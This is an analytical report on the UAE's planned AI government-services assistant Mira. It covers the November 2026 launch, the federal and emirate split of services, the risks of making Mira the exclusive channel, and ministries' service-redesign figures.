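# Mira, the UAE's AI assistant for government services

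## What the UAE announced and what Mira is meant to do

Mira is an AI assistant through which the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to deliver its services from March 2027. Users will describe what they need, such as a passport renewal, in ordinary language, and the software will find the right service and carry out the procedure. Its official English name is "UAE Government Concierge Agent". Mira is not yet in use, so almost everything known about it comes from officials' statements and press reports of them.

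### The launch

Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, who is also the UAE's prime minister and vice president, launched Mira on 23 November 2026. The launch took place at the Dubai Exhibition Centre in Expo City, according to The National's *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026) and the fullest press account, Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026). Sheikh Mohammed wrote on X that day that the federal government's 1,000 most important officials were present; 24.ae's *الإمارات تطلق "ميرة".. مساعداً حكومياً بالذكاء الاصطناعي ينجز المعاملات بالمحادثة* (2026) reprints the post in full. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who chairs the Presidential Court and supervises the national AI programme that produced Mira, also attended.

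Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, presented the project and called Mira the first government assistant designed to work for all citizens and residents (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). He described it as part of a decades-long effort to make public offices easier to deal with, during which Sheikh Mohammed once ordered the doors between officials and customers removed. Mohamed bin Taliah, Assistant Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Government Knowledge Exchange, explained how the assistant would work.

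"Mira" was also one of three names that Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital-government agency, offered in a 2025 public vote to name a cartoon girl, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches first AI-powered 'Emirati Family'*. No official has stated a link between the cartoon and the assistant.

### What the officials promised

Sheikh Mohammed's post is the closest thing to a public specification. In it, he promises a single interface for all government services, in the form of a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. The assistant is meant to answer questions about government transactions and carry out the transactions itself, coordinating with every entity involved. It is also meant to recognise users, provide their official documents, and work at any time and from anywhere.

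Bin Taliah said people would no longer have to remember which entity provides a service or work out its requirements, Saseendran reported. Mira would draw on information that government entities already hold, and would prepare and present the necessary documents itself. According to Al Bayan, the user explains what they need, and Mira then helps them identify the service and complete its steps, which include reviewing the data, confirming the request and finishing the transaction. Al Bayan sensibly adds that the steps will depend on each service's requirements, so a single conversation may hide very different procedures.

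Sheikh Mohammed gave five examples of users. The table's last column sorts these examples by what the software would have to do, which he did not specify.

| User | Request | What Mira would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Parent of a pupil at a government school | Ask how the child is doing | Look up a record |
| Patient | Follow appointments and talk to a doctor by phone | Look up a record and connect a call |
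| Investor | Renew contracts | Change an official record |
| Pensioner | Ask about pension payments | Look up a record |
| Citizen | Renew a passport or identity card | Change an official record and obtain a new document |

Only the investor and the passport holder clearly need Mira to complete a transaction. A chatbot with a secure login and a connection to the right database could serve the parent and the pensioner. An assistant that mostly looked things up at the March launch would therefore match much of the announcement without testing the harder task of completing transactions.

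The examples are also more relevant to citizens. Foreign nationals make up the large majority of the UAE's population, and most of them live there on a residence permit that depends on a job, a relative or an investment. They do not hold Emirati passports, they mostly send their children to private schools, and the state pension schemes do not generally cover them. They more often need a residence permit, a work permit or an identity card from the federal government. The launch did address some of these needs. *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services*, a report by TAG 91.1, a Dubai radio station for Filipino listeners, mentions visa renewals and help for business owners with work permits and employee contracts. Sheikh Mohammed may have had employee contracts in mind in his example of an investor, although he did not specify in his post which contracts he meant.

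It is unclear what visitors will be able to ask Mira for. Sheikh Mohammed included them, but Al Gergawi spoke of citizens and residents, and 24.ae described the first services as priorities for those two groups.

Sheikh Mohammed's post gives only a launch date, "starting from March 2027". The first services will cover identity documents, residency, passport renewal, education and health. Bin Taliah gave a less firm date for the rest, saying the government will add services in phases and aims to have all of them in Mira by the end of 2027. The first release is due a little over three months after the announcement, which leaves about ten months to add everything else.

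### Federal and emirate governments

"All government services" is narrower than it sounds, because the UAE has two levels of government. The country is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has its own ruler and administration. The federal government sits above them and has a president, a cabinet and ministries. The constitution reserves some subjects for the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality and passports, and leaves the rest to the emirates. For example, the federal government issues Emirati passports, while the government of Dubai issues trade licences to restaurants in Dubai.

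The two largest emirates already have popular service apps. Abu Dhabi's TAMM offers more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow more than 380, according to figures published with Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). Residents use the apps to pay bills and renew vehicle registrations. Households in Dubai and Abu Dhabi can therefore run many of their errands without dealing with a federal ministry.

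Mira is a federal project. Two days after the launch, the Cabinet told all federal entities to connect their services to it, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), but the instruction does not mention the emirates' own departments. TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* describes the wider programme as also covering federal operations, procedures and services. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, told Al Bayan in *«ميرة».. مساعد شخصي يعيد رسم مستقبل الخدمات الحكومية* (2026) that Mira would make it easier to link federal and local services. He may be right, but he was reacting to the news rather than announcing a plan. The safer reading of "all services by the end of 2027" is therefore all federal services.

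Even then, the official examples fall on both sides of the boundary. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own health authorities, and Abu Dhabi runs its own pension fund. The records of a patient at a public hospital in Dubai, or of a retired civil servant in Abu Dhabi, may therefore be in an emirate's system, which Mira could reach only if that emirate agreed to a connection. Mira is meant to spare users from having to know which government holds their records, so it will matter a great deal whether it refers them to TAMM or DubaiNow when it can't handle a request, or simply stops.

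### From a chatbot to an agent

A chatbot answers typed or spoken questions using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce language. If a user asks about renewing a passport, a chatbot can list the documents, state the fee and give a link, but the user still has to open the link, fill in the form, pay and submit.

Agentic AI uses the same kind of model to operate other software. Developers connect the model to tools that let it request data from other computer systems or send them instructions. Given a goal, the model chooses a first step, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, continuing until it reaches the goal or needs something from a person. For the passport, an agent could retrieve the holder's record, check the expiry date, fill in the application, show it to the holder for approval, take the payment and submit the file.

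A user can notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already filed an application or paid a fee by the time the user notices its mistake.

Al Hammouri drew the same distinction when commenting on the launch, describing a move from providing information and digital services to carrying out transactions on the user's behalf. El-Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, said the government would become responsible for coordinating the procedure, so people would no longer have to move between institutions. Both men work at public institutions and welcomed the project, so their remarks are better evidence of what the government intends than of whether it will succeed.

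It is less certain how independently Mira will act. In April 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed set the target of moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI, he spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to the English text of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The Arabic term that officials use for agentic AI translates literally as "assisting artificial intelligence", which suggests something more modest. The functions that Sheikh Mohammed and bin Taliah described in November would mainly help applicants, with Mira preparing, coordinating and submitting their applications. "Decision-making" could also include the work of the officials who have legal authority to grant or refuse those applications. Software that approves work permits would exercise public power, and it would need much stronger safeguards than software that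 only fills in the applications. In his column on Mira, bin Bishr reminds readers that people should stay in control of their AI agents, which is relevant in both cases.

### What U-Ask already does

The federal government has for some time run a conversational assistant called U-Ask, which gives the best available picture of Mira's starting point. The UAE Government's description, dated 17 July 2026, presents U-Ask as a tool for reaching government information and services in natural language. Large language models interpret what the user wants and write the answer, and U-Ask then guides the user to the relevant service. It communicates in Arabic and English and can translate its responses into more than 30 languages. The description also mentions text, voice and video, with particular attention to older people and people with disabilities.

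U-Ask works with UAE Pass, the national digital identity that people use to log in to services and sign documents, and connects to other government systems through APIs, which let programs exchange data. Federal entities can use these connections to tailor information to the person who has logged in. So several features that sounded new in November, such as plain-language requests, personal answers and a choice of languages, already exist in some form.

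The July description says U-Ask helps users to "complete government transactions more easily", but it describes U-Ask guiding them to the right service, where they presumably still fill in and submit the form. It does not show U-Ask completing a transaction by itself, which is what Mira is meant to do. This is a large step in practice, because a system that changes a record needs far more permission and testing than one that only reads it. It may look small technically, since the login and many of the connections are already in place.

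There is little published evidence on U-Ask's own performance. The UAE Government links it to an estimated 11 million fewer visits to service centres, but the estimate covers digital initiatives "such as U-Ask" and does not show U-Ask's share of the reduction or how often its answers were right. It remains unclear whether Mira will replace U-Ask, develop from it or run alongside it.

### What the government had not published

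By the end of November 2026, a week after the launch, the government had not named the language model behind Mira or the company that supplies it. The likely candidates are the partners in FedAI, the shared federal platform for building and running AI agents, since it would be natural for Mira to run on FedAI and use a partner's model. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported that a first group of 17 companies became partners on 27 November. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) names six of them: the telecommunications group e&, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and Arabic.AI, a UAE company that develops its own Arabic language models. The reports on the partners do not connect any of them with Mira, and a company can join such a platform to supply data storage or office software instead of a model.

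The choice of model matters because models differ in how well they handle spoken Arabic, how often they make up answers, and whether a government can run them on its own machines. Without its name, outsiders cannot look up even general test scores for the model that will read people's passport and health records.

Terms of use were also missing. These would normally set out what users agree to when Mira submits something in their name, and who bears the cost if the submission is wrong. For example, they could establish whether the government or the applicant is responsible if Mira makes a mistake renewing a work permit and the applicant is fined for lateness.

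The government had not released any test results either. Officials did offer some figures, and TAG 91.1 reported that Mira would cut the time for renewing an Emirati passport from five minutes to two. That figure is a forecast for a service that has not opened, and it came without the number of people who had tried the service or the share of renewals that went through correctly.

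## Putting all federal services behind one assistant

The federal government had been working on agentic AI for seven months before it announced a single assistant for the public. Its earlier decisions were mostly about how officials would do their work. The requirement that every federal entity connect its services to Mira came on 25 November 2026, two days after the launch.

### The decisions from April to November

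The programme began at a Cabinet meeting on 23 April, where Sheikh Mohammed set the two-year target for agentic AI. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mansour oversees the programme and Al Gergawi chairs the taskforce that carries it out. During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and entities on how well and how quickly they adopt the technology. That gives ministers a stronger reason to connect services early than to hold back those that aren't ready.

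At the same meeting the Cabinet approved several policies that a single assistant would need. One replaces the entities' separate approaches to service design with a common federal model. Under another, entities should collect each piece of information once and share it securely, so that a ministry does not ask people for information another ministry already has. The Cabinet also approved a guide to digital projects, which encourages entities to reuse shared systems such as digital identity, run pilots and avoid duplication. The April announcement did not mention a single assistant for the public.

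In May the government launched its first four AI agents at a retreat in Abu Dhabi for more than 400 ministers and officials. The agents support procurement teams, check data in tax audits, run IT support, and find information for employees who deal with the public, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The last, labelled "customer happiness", sounds closest to Mira, but Mira will talk to the public directly, so no employee can notice a wrong answer before it is passed on. The government gave no performance figures for the four agents at the launch, so they offer little evidence of how well Mira will work. That month the Cabinet also approved rules for introducing agentic AI across ministries, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

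On 2 September the Cabinet then approved another tool for government insiders, the Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse policies and legislation, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). Sheikh Mohammed also said that the government's annual meetings, planned for 8 to 10 November, would review how entities were using AI to improve their services, Dubai Media Office reported.

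At the launch of Mira, Al Gergawi said it followed Sheikh Mohammed's announcement in October of a new direction for government services, Saseendran reported. It is unclear from that brief description whether Sheikh Mohammed had already decided on a single assistant. By 23 November he had, and he said he had "approved" offering "one interface" for all government services. Two days later the Cabinet reviewed the plan for introducing Mira and issued an instruction to carry out the idea.

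### What federal entities must do

Every federal entity must link its services to Mira on a Cabinet-approved schedule, according to the state news agency's text in Gulf News. Sheikh Mohammed also ordered the formation of executive teams to speed up the work. The requirement covers bodies such as the Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security, which issues passports and identity cards, and the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation, which issues work permits.

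He gave no deadline for any particular entity and no penalty for missing one. The Arabic version of his post in Al Bayan uses the plural "time plans", so entities probably have different schedules, which would fit the phased launch.

He also did not define "connect", and entities could interpret the word differently. The ministry that issues work permits could let Mira read its published requirements and send employers to the existing website. It could instead let Mira look up the status of an application, or submit an application and return the finished permit. Only the last option would deliver what Sheikh Mohammed promised at the launch, but a ministry under pressure to show progress might count any of them as a connection.

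The federal government has 1,633 digital services, according to figures that tbreak attributes to the government's media office. Connecting all of them between the Cabinet meeting and the end of 2027 would mean adding about 125 a month. The total may shrink if entities merge services first, and some services will be far easier to connect than others. Still, most of the work will probably come after the March release.

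The taskforce has started preparing. Al Bayan reported on 30 November that Al Gergawi had attended a workshop for government leaders and service teams on getting entities ready for March. He told them that the government was moving from developing services to redesigning the whole experience of using them, a much bigger task than adding a connection. The headline of Emirates 24|7's *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’* (2026) mentioned only "priority services" for March.

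### Whether other channels will close

Some Arabic coverage of the Cabinet meeting suggested that Mira would be the only way to reach the government, rather than an additional one. Al-Ittihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported in a headline that the Cabinet had approved Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for the UAE government's services. The broadcaster Sky News Arabia used the same phrase in a nearly identical headline, so both probably took it from a shared official text.

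Sheikh Mohammed did not use the word "exclusive" in his own post about the meeting, in Arabic or English, and Gulf News left it out of its headline. Neither his posts of 23 and 25 November nor Al Bayan's account of the workshop mentions closing any app, website or service centre.

In its strictest sense, "exclusive" would mean that people can get federal services only through Mira. That cannot be true in March 2027, when Mira will offer only the priority services and people will still need the existing channels for the rest. If the government does mean to close those channels, it could close them service by service during 2027, or all at once after the last service has moved.

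The Cabinet may instead want only to stop each ministry from building its own assistant, while leaving existing websites and counters open. This would fit the April guide's advice against duplication and spare people from choosing between a dozen government chatbots. Both meanings are plausible, and it is unclear from the headlines which one the Cabinet intended, though people who rely on a service centre need to know.

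### The case for one exclusive assistant

The federal government's services are currently spread across separate apps. People downloaded these apps 15.8 million times in 2025, according to tbreak, in a country of about 11 million. Some people will have downloaded the same app more than once, for example after losing a phone, but the number suggests that many users need several apps. Someone who deals with the government twice a year has to find the right app, remember how it works and perhaps update it first. One assistant would remove most of that effort.

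Mira could also make standards more uniform. If every request passes through the same system, the government can require the same confirmation step before each payment, the same wording for a refusal and the same way to complain. It can also see where people get stuck across all entities, which is hard when each entity keeps separate records for its own app.

Another advantage of making the assistant exclusive is that it forces the entities to finish connecting their services to it. As long as a ministry's old app works, the ministry can put off the difficult connections and send users back to the app. Two channels also cost more to run than one, and they can give conflicting information, with Mira listing one fee and the website another.

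Putting all federal services behind one assistant creates a single point of failure, meaning one part whose breakdown stops everything. The federal government handled more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or about 35,000 an hour on average. If Mira were the only way to use these services, an afternoon's outage would delay well over 100,000 transactions. Most people could try again the next day, but a resident whose permit expires that evening might face a fine.

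A language model can also fail while appearing to work, which is harder to notice than an outage. Suppose an update makes Mira confuse two kinds of residence permit. The fault would affect one entity's users if each entity had its own app, but with a shared assistant it could affect everyone who asks about residency. Some of them would not find out until an official rejected their application. If the old website were still open, they could check the answer or apply there.

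Making Mira the only option would also make it harder to tell whether people find it better than an older app, which can be judged by how many choose Mira and come back to it when both are available. Without that choice, high usage would show only that people needed the service.

### Alternatives to exclusivity

Running Mira beside the existing channels looks better than replacing them for the first year or two, because nobody yet knows how often Mira will complete a request correctly. The government could close old channels later, one service at a time, once Mira had handled that service reliably for some months. Passport renewal might qualify early, since the procedure is common and fairly standard. A rare procedure with many exceptions might need a staffed counter for much longer.

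A fallback website that hardly anyone uses will go out of date unless somebody has the job of maintaining it, and an outdated site may fail on the same day Mira does. Mira and the website also share some weaknesses. If the passport database goes down, for example, neither can renew a passport.

A more radical design would let people use their own assistant. The government would let approved outside software connect to its systems, so a person could ask a commercial AI agent or their bank's app to renew a permit. Britain's tax authority does something similar for VAT, a sales tax. Businesses file their returns through commercial software that connects to the authority's systems.

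The UAE laid some of the groundwork in February 2025, when its Cabinet approved an "API-First Policy" (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet approves National Cybersecurity Strategy, API-First Policy*). "API-first" generally means that developers plan connections for other programs from the start, instead of adding them after building the screens people use. This makes outside assistants easier to support, but a government can also restrict these connections to its own systems.

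The best argument for open connections is that a government-run assistant might put the government's interests ahead of the user's. Bin Bishr says people should control their AI agents, which is harder when the government runs the agent. Someone disputing a fine, for example, would be asking for help from software that belongs to the government that imposed the fine. Mira might give good advice, but the user couldn't easily tell. Competition would help too, since people could leave a bad assistant for a better one. A company could build a version for blind users, or one for small firms with many employees.

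The risks are considerable, however. The government would have to decide which companies to trust with access to residency and health records, and fraudsters would have a new kind of app to imitate. When something went wrong, the user, the company and the ministry could blame one another. People who paid for a good assistant might also get better service from the state than others. The Cabinet wants government AI to run on FedAI, which Sheikh Mohammed described as "unified, secure and sovereign", and letting foreign companies' agents handle transactions would fit poorly with that aim. Open connections therefore seem unlikely in 2027, although the government could offer them alongside Mira.

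### People who cannot use the assistant

Sheikh Mohammed promised an assistant on every phone. Smartphones are very common in the UAE, but not everyone who owns one can use it to get a residence permit. The phone may be broken, shared or out of data. Some people have trouble reading, seeing or hearing. Others use everyday apps easily but do not want to entrust a passport application to software they suspect of making things up.

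Mira could make government services easier to use for people who struggle to read, because speaking to an assistant is simpler for them than filling in a form. A patient conversation may also suit older people better than a page of menus. People would not need a smartphone if they could reach Mira by an ordinary phone call, but Sheikh Mohammed did not say whether they will be able to.

Many residents already deal with the government through somebody else. Employers apply for most work permits, and private "typing centres" fill in official applications for a fee. If the government closed its own service centres, people who needed help would probably turn to typing centres, relatives or colleagues. They might hand over an unlocked phone, giving the helper access to everything Mira can do in their name.

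It would be better to keep staffed counters and let the employees there use Mira on a visitor's behalf. The government would still have a single system with uniform rules, and people would still have someone to talk to. The government would save less money, however, because it would still have to pay for staff and premises. Another option is to allow exemptions, as Denmark does. It requires most residents to receive official letters through a digital mailbox, but people who cannot use it may apply to get their letters on paper. Exemptions from Mira would work only if the people who received them could still use a counter or a paper form.

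### The boundary with the emirates' services

Even if federal services were available only through Mira, most people would still have another government app on their phones, because the Cabinet's instruction does not cover Abu Dhabi's TAMM or Dubai's DubaiNow. TAMM alone offers more than 1,200 services, compared with the federal government's 1,633, although the two governments may count services differently.

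The division complicates even requests that look purely federal. A resident of Abu Dhabi who wants to bring a spouse to the UAE applies for a federal residence permit, but usually needs a tenancy contract registered in Abu Dhabi's own system as proof of housing. Unless Mira can fetch the contract from that system, the applicant will have to find and upload it, an errand that Mira should make unnecessary.

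The government has made the most progress on sharing records. The data-sharing policy that the Cabinet approved in April provides for integration across "federal and local entities and the private sector", according to Dubai Media Office, where "local" means the emirates' own departments. The policy could give Mira a way to obtain the tenancy contract, but it does not by itself let Mira carry out an emirate's transactions.

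A political agreement may be easier to reach than the constitutional division suggests, because some of the same people hold office in both the federal and emirate governments. Sheikh Mohammed heads the federal government and rules Dubai. His son Sheikh Hamdan, who attended the launch, is a federal deputy prime minister and chairs Dubai's Executive Council, as Al Bayan notes. Sheikh Mansour is a brother of the ruler of Abu Dhabi. But Abu Dhabi and Dubai have spent years building their apps, and TAMM has its own AI functions, so neither emirate has an obvious reason to give up its direct contact with users.

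If a restaurant owner in Dubai asked Mira to renew a trade licence, Mira could open DubaiNow at the right page. With a little more cooperation, it could also pass on the owner's details to save retyping them. Renewing the licence inside Mira would require Dubai to let a federal system change its records. Sheikh Mohammed did not say in his November statements which of these, if any, he had in mind.

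## Redesigning services so that an assistant can run them

In practice, the redesign that Al Gergawi has called for means removing or merging a service's steps, forms and documents before automating it. Some ministries started this work before Mira was announced, and their figures give an idea of what redesign can achieve.

### Why simplify a service first

A company that wants to hire one worker from abroad needs a quota, which is permission to hire a certain number of workers, and then a work permit. The worker needs a medical test, a residence permit and an identity card. A UAE Government directory lists the quota, work permit, medical test and identity card as separate services, each with its own link. Several of them require the same details, such as the worker's name and passport number, so somebody may have to enter these repeatedly.

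Mira could do that typing however long the form, so a government in a hurry might leave its procedures alone and put a conversation in front of them. That might be good enough for a short procedure, but small errors add up on a long form. If an assistant fills in each field correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes in different fields are unrelated, it would complete a 72-field form without any mistake only about 48% of the time (0.99⁷²). The figure rises to 69% with 37 fields and 90% with 10. Real mistakes tend to cluster, since one misread passport can spoil several fields, so length probably matters less than this calculation suggests. Removing fields would still leave fewer chances for error.

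Requiring people to upload documents that the state already holds causes a different problem. If an employer uploads a scan of a worker's degree certificate, someone or something has to read it and judge whether it is genuine. The Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) now checks qualifications through a direct link to the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research. The link cut processing from ten minutes to less than one, according to MoHRE (2026). It should also make forgery harder, although any mistake in the education ministry's records will now carry over into the work permit.

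When approvals are split between entities and one has to wait for another's decision, Mira will have to wait too, however well it handles the conversation. The entities can shorten the delay only by working at the same time, accepting each other's checks or dropping an approval. MoHRE has done something like this for the "establishment card", which registers a company with the ministry. It now issues the card automatically when the company applies to its emirate's Department of Economic Development. This precedent is encouraging because it joins a federal procedure to a local one.

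Some steps, however, exist to protect people. A worker who has to read and accept a written job offer before the permit is issued can notice that the salary is lower than the recruiter promised. Removing that step would speed up hiring but make it easier to cheat workers.

Other complications come from the law. *12 different types of UAE work permits* (Tabrez, 2026) lists permits for overseas hires, job transfers, students and private teachers, among others. Under the *Cabinet Resolution of 2022 Concerning the Executive Regulations* (UAE Cabinet, 2022), a temporary permit covers a job that by its nature lasts a limited time, while a "mission" permit lets a company recruit someone from abroad for temporary work or a fixed project. An employer who tells Mira "I need a welder for three months" could need either permit, so Mira would have to ask where the welder is. MoHRE could put both permits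 on one form fairly easily, but abolishing the distinction would require changing the rules.

### The national guide to designing services

The National Committee for Agentic AI, which Al Gergawi chairs, has issued a practical guide in Arabic to help government entities design services with agentic AI. An English summary by the UAE Government (2026), dated 2 September, lists what an assistant should be able to do. This report adds the example of a resident renewing her husband's residence permit to show what each step might involve.

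1. **Understand the user's need.** She says her husband's visa is about to run out. The assistant works out that she means a family residence permit and not a tourist visa.
2. **Identify the required steps.** These might include a medical test, proof of health insurance and a fee.
3. **Use available information.** The government already has her own permit and the marriage certificate from the first application, so the assistant shouldn't ask for them again.
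4. **Carry out authorised actions.** Once she has approved the application, the assistant submits it.
5. **Follow the request through to completion.** If the authority wants another document, the assistant tells her, and it later delivers the permit.

The guide also calls for protecting users' privacy and providing human support when needed.

Each step creates work for the entity that provides the service. To let an assistant identify the requirements, officials have to write them down completely, including exceptions that experienced staff may know from memory. They also have to decide which actions the assistant may take, and they need a system that can report an application's status at any time. An entity that has only a web form and a shared email inbox will struggle to report that status, even if its form is short.

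In the summary, the government describes the finished service but gives no test for deciding which requirements to drop. Deciding what to drop is harder, because the official who drops a document check may get the blame for the next fraud, while applicants bear most of the burden of keeping it.

Entities also have little time. At a workshop for 50 federal entities, the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs asked them to choose services or processes that they could redesign around agentic AI and launch within 90 days, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. For its own work, the ministry plans to move more gradually, assessing readiness first, then building skills, running pilots and launching specialised agents before full rollout, TradeArabia reported. Entities have time for about one 90-day cycle before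 Mira's March release. That may be enough to connect a service that an entity has already simplified, but it is very little for one that needs new legislation or another entity's agreement. The deadline therefore favours easy services over those that cause people the most trouble.

### The Ministry of Industry's example

Sultan Al Jaber, the Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, presented a completed redesign at the launch. 24.ae reported that his ministry first asked customers and industrial investors for their views, then cut its requirements. It merged 15 services for industrial investors into one. Some transactions that used to take five days now take five minutes, and others are immediate. Investors now fill in no fields, down from 275. Preparing an exemption request, probably for customs duty on factory supplies, takes one minute instead of 15. Al Jaber said the changes save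 employees about 14,600 hours a year.

The 14,600 hours saved equal roughly nine full-time posts if an employee works 36.5 hours a week for 45 weeks, or about 1,640 hours a year. On a 2,080-hour year, with no leave or holidays, they equal seven. Either would be a useful but modest gain for one ministry. The total is exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, so the ministry may have estimated a daily saving and multiplied it rather than measuring the hours.

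The fall from five days to five minutes is more impressive, but applications probably spent much of the five days waiting in a queue. An application can take days to finish even if the official needs only ten minutes for it. Al Jaber's figure also covers only "some" transactions. He did not give an average or say how many applications there were, how many still go to an official, or how many the ministry later has to correct.

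"Zero fields" could mean that the ministry has stopped asking some questions, that it now answers some from existing records, or both. Only the second change can produce errors, for example if the company register is outdated. An investor who types nothing may also check the details less carefully before confirming them.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from AI. Merging forms and connecting databases could explain most of it, and governments did both long before language models existed. This helps Mira, because a service that already works without a form is much easier to offer through a conversation. But industrial investors are an unusually convenient group to start with. Their companies are registered and licensed, so the government already has much more information about them than about a family that has just arrived in the country.

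### Work permits

Abdulrahman Al Awar, who heads MoHRE and is acting minister of higher education, also spoke at the launch. 24.ae summed up his theme as saving time for businesses. In the year before the launch, MoHRE published detailed figures on its services as part of the Zero Government Bureaucracy programme, a federal campaign to remove unnecessary procedures. The table combines figures from its February 2026 statement and an earlier one by MoHRE (2025).

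| Service or task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New work permit | 72 fields | 37 fields and half as many documents |
| New permit for a domestic worker | 40 fields, two days | 10 fields, one day, no attachments |
| "Work Bundle", a shared platform for permits and related services | 50 fields | 16 fields |
| Checking a transaction's documents | 10 minutes | Less than one minute |
| Additional quota request that needs no human review | 10 days | One second |

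The ministry removed three quarters of the fields and all the attachments from the domestic worker's permit application, but the time it takes fell only by half. Something other than the paperwork must account for much of the remaining day. By contrast, the ministry reported a 95% cut in completion time for an ordinary new permit, although that form still has 37 fields.

Some of the ministry's other claims are hard to interpret. For example, it describes cancelling a work permit as a single procedure with "zero steps". In *UAE's MoHRE accelerates digital transformation with AI-driven work permit services*, Al Hammadi describes work permits being issued to establishments automatically, without documents or a manual application. That is hard to reconcile with the 37 fields for a new permit, though he may have been describing quotas.

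The ministry's clearest use of AI is in checking documents. Its software examines identity cards, passports, employment contracts and the quality of photographs. Rasheed (2026), in *UAE labour market*, argues that such software has become part of the ministry's basic operations and is no longer just an aid to employees. Rasheed is probably right about the scale, since the ministry credits the checks with automatically completing more than 11 million transactions. But the published figures cover speed and volume, not how often the software accepts a forged passport or rejects a genuine one.

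With quotas, the software makes a decision. It grants an initial quota after checking that the company is eligible. For additional workers, it predicts how many the company will need and approves some requests automatically. If it finds the quota insufficient, the case goes to a committee. Such committees predate the AI system. MoHRE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (203) of 2022* (2022), which regulates electronic quotas, already refers to permanent committees for work permits.

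Between February and October 2025, the system handled about 175,000 of 310,000 requests automatically. The ministry described this as a 56% reduction in human effort, but 56% is the share of requests automated. The other 135,000 were probably harder than average, so the work may have fallen by less. The split is still a useful guide to what Mira might achieve. Even in a service that the ministry presents as a success, people remained involved in more than four in ten requests.

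In June 2026 the ministry started a new phase of simplifying requirements and redesigning the steps of its work permit services, Al-Ittihad reported.

### What the 16 million transactions were

In July 2026 the ministry announced that it had completed about 16 million transactions in the first half of the year. The state news agency's text, published in Al Bayan's *"الموارد البشرية والتوطين" تنجز 16 مليون معاملة رقمية خلال النصف الأول* (2026), calls them "digital transactions" completed through a smart system supported by AI. MEA Tech Watch's headline, *UAE's MOHRE completes 16 million AI-powered digital transactions*, describes the transactions themselves as "AI-powered".

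Most people would expect an "AI-powered" transaction to be more than a digital one that uses AI somewhere. If an employer submits a request through an app and an official approves it, the transaction is already digital, and the system may also use AI, perhaps only to check a photograph.

The ministry's figures for 2025 help show what it was probably counting. It reported more than 18 million "smart transactions" in the first half of the year (MoHRE, 2025), and about 13 million transactions "without human intervention" from January to 10 December. The second total is smaller although it covers almost twice as long, so people must have handled many of the "smart" transactions.

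At the 2025 rate, the ministry would complete about 7 million transactions without human intervention in six months. If all 16 million in 2026 were completed this way, the rate more than doubled within a year. That is possible, but the ministry didn't claim such an increase, though it would have had good reason to. The 16 million more likely correspond to the 18 million "smart" transactions from the year before. The total would then have fallen by about 11%, which fits poorly with the ministry's remark that use of its digital channels keeps growing, unless it changed how it counts transactions.

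The 13 million is therefore the better figure for what the ministry's software can finish alone, though it combines AI with ordinary automation. A fixed rule can update a company's file when its address changes, without any AI. The ministry also didn't say what counts as a transaction. Granting a quota, checking a passport and cancelling a permit might each count as one, so hiring a single worker could add several to the total.

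### Which services come first

Accounts of the launch agree on the five areas planned for March 2027, but work permits are less certain. TAG 91.1 mentioned them among Mira's uses, but Saseendran's account of the priorities bin Taliah listed does not include them. Bin Taliah said the first services would "include" the five areas, so the list may grow. For now, work permits seem a likely early addition rather than a commitment for March.

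The five priorities are areas, not individual services, so "residency" could mean renewing a permit, sponsoring a newborn child or appealing against a refusal. The table shows how the main procedures generally work today. Its last column lists cases that are likely to need an official's or professional's judgement, whatever interface people use.

| Area | Who applies | Who decides | What is already automatic or online | Where judgement is likely |
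|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity cards | Citizens and residents | Federal Authority for Identity, Citizenship, Customs and Port Security | Online application and payment | Conflicting records or doubts about identity |
| Residence permits | Employers, relatives acting as sponsors, and some residents for themselves | The same authority, or Dubai's residency directorate for permits in Dubai | Online application and renewal | Security concerns, unusual family circumstances |
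| Passport renewal | Emirati citizens | The same federal authority | Online renewal | Lost passports, disputes over a child's guardianship |
| Education | Parents, students and graduates | Schools and the education ministries, with separate regulators for private schools in some emirates | Checks of qualifications for work permits | Placing a pupil, assessing an unfamiliar foreign degree |
| Health | Patients | Doctors and health providers, federal or local | Online appointment booking | Diagnosis, treatment and urgency |
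| Work permits (not confirmed for March) | Mostly employers | MoHRE | Document checks and some quotas | Quota requests that go to a committee |

Passport renewal looks like the easiest transaction for Mira to complete. One authority handles the decision and already has the old passport on file, and most renewals raise no question of eligibility. There is also little left to simplify, since renewal already takes five minutes according to officials' figures. A successful demonstration with passports would therefore be little evidence of how Mira would handle harder services.

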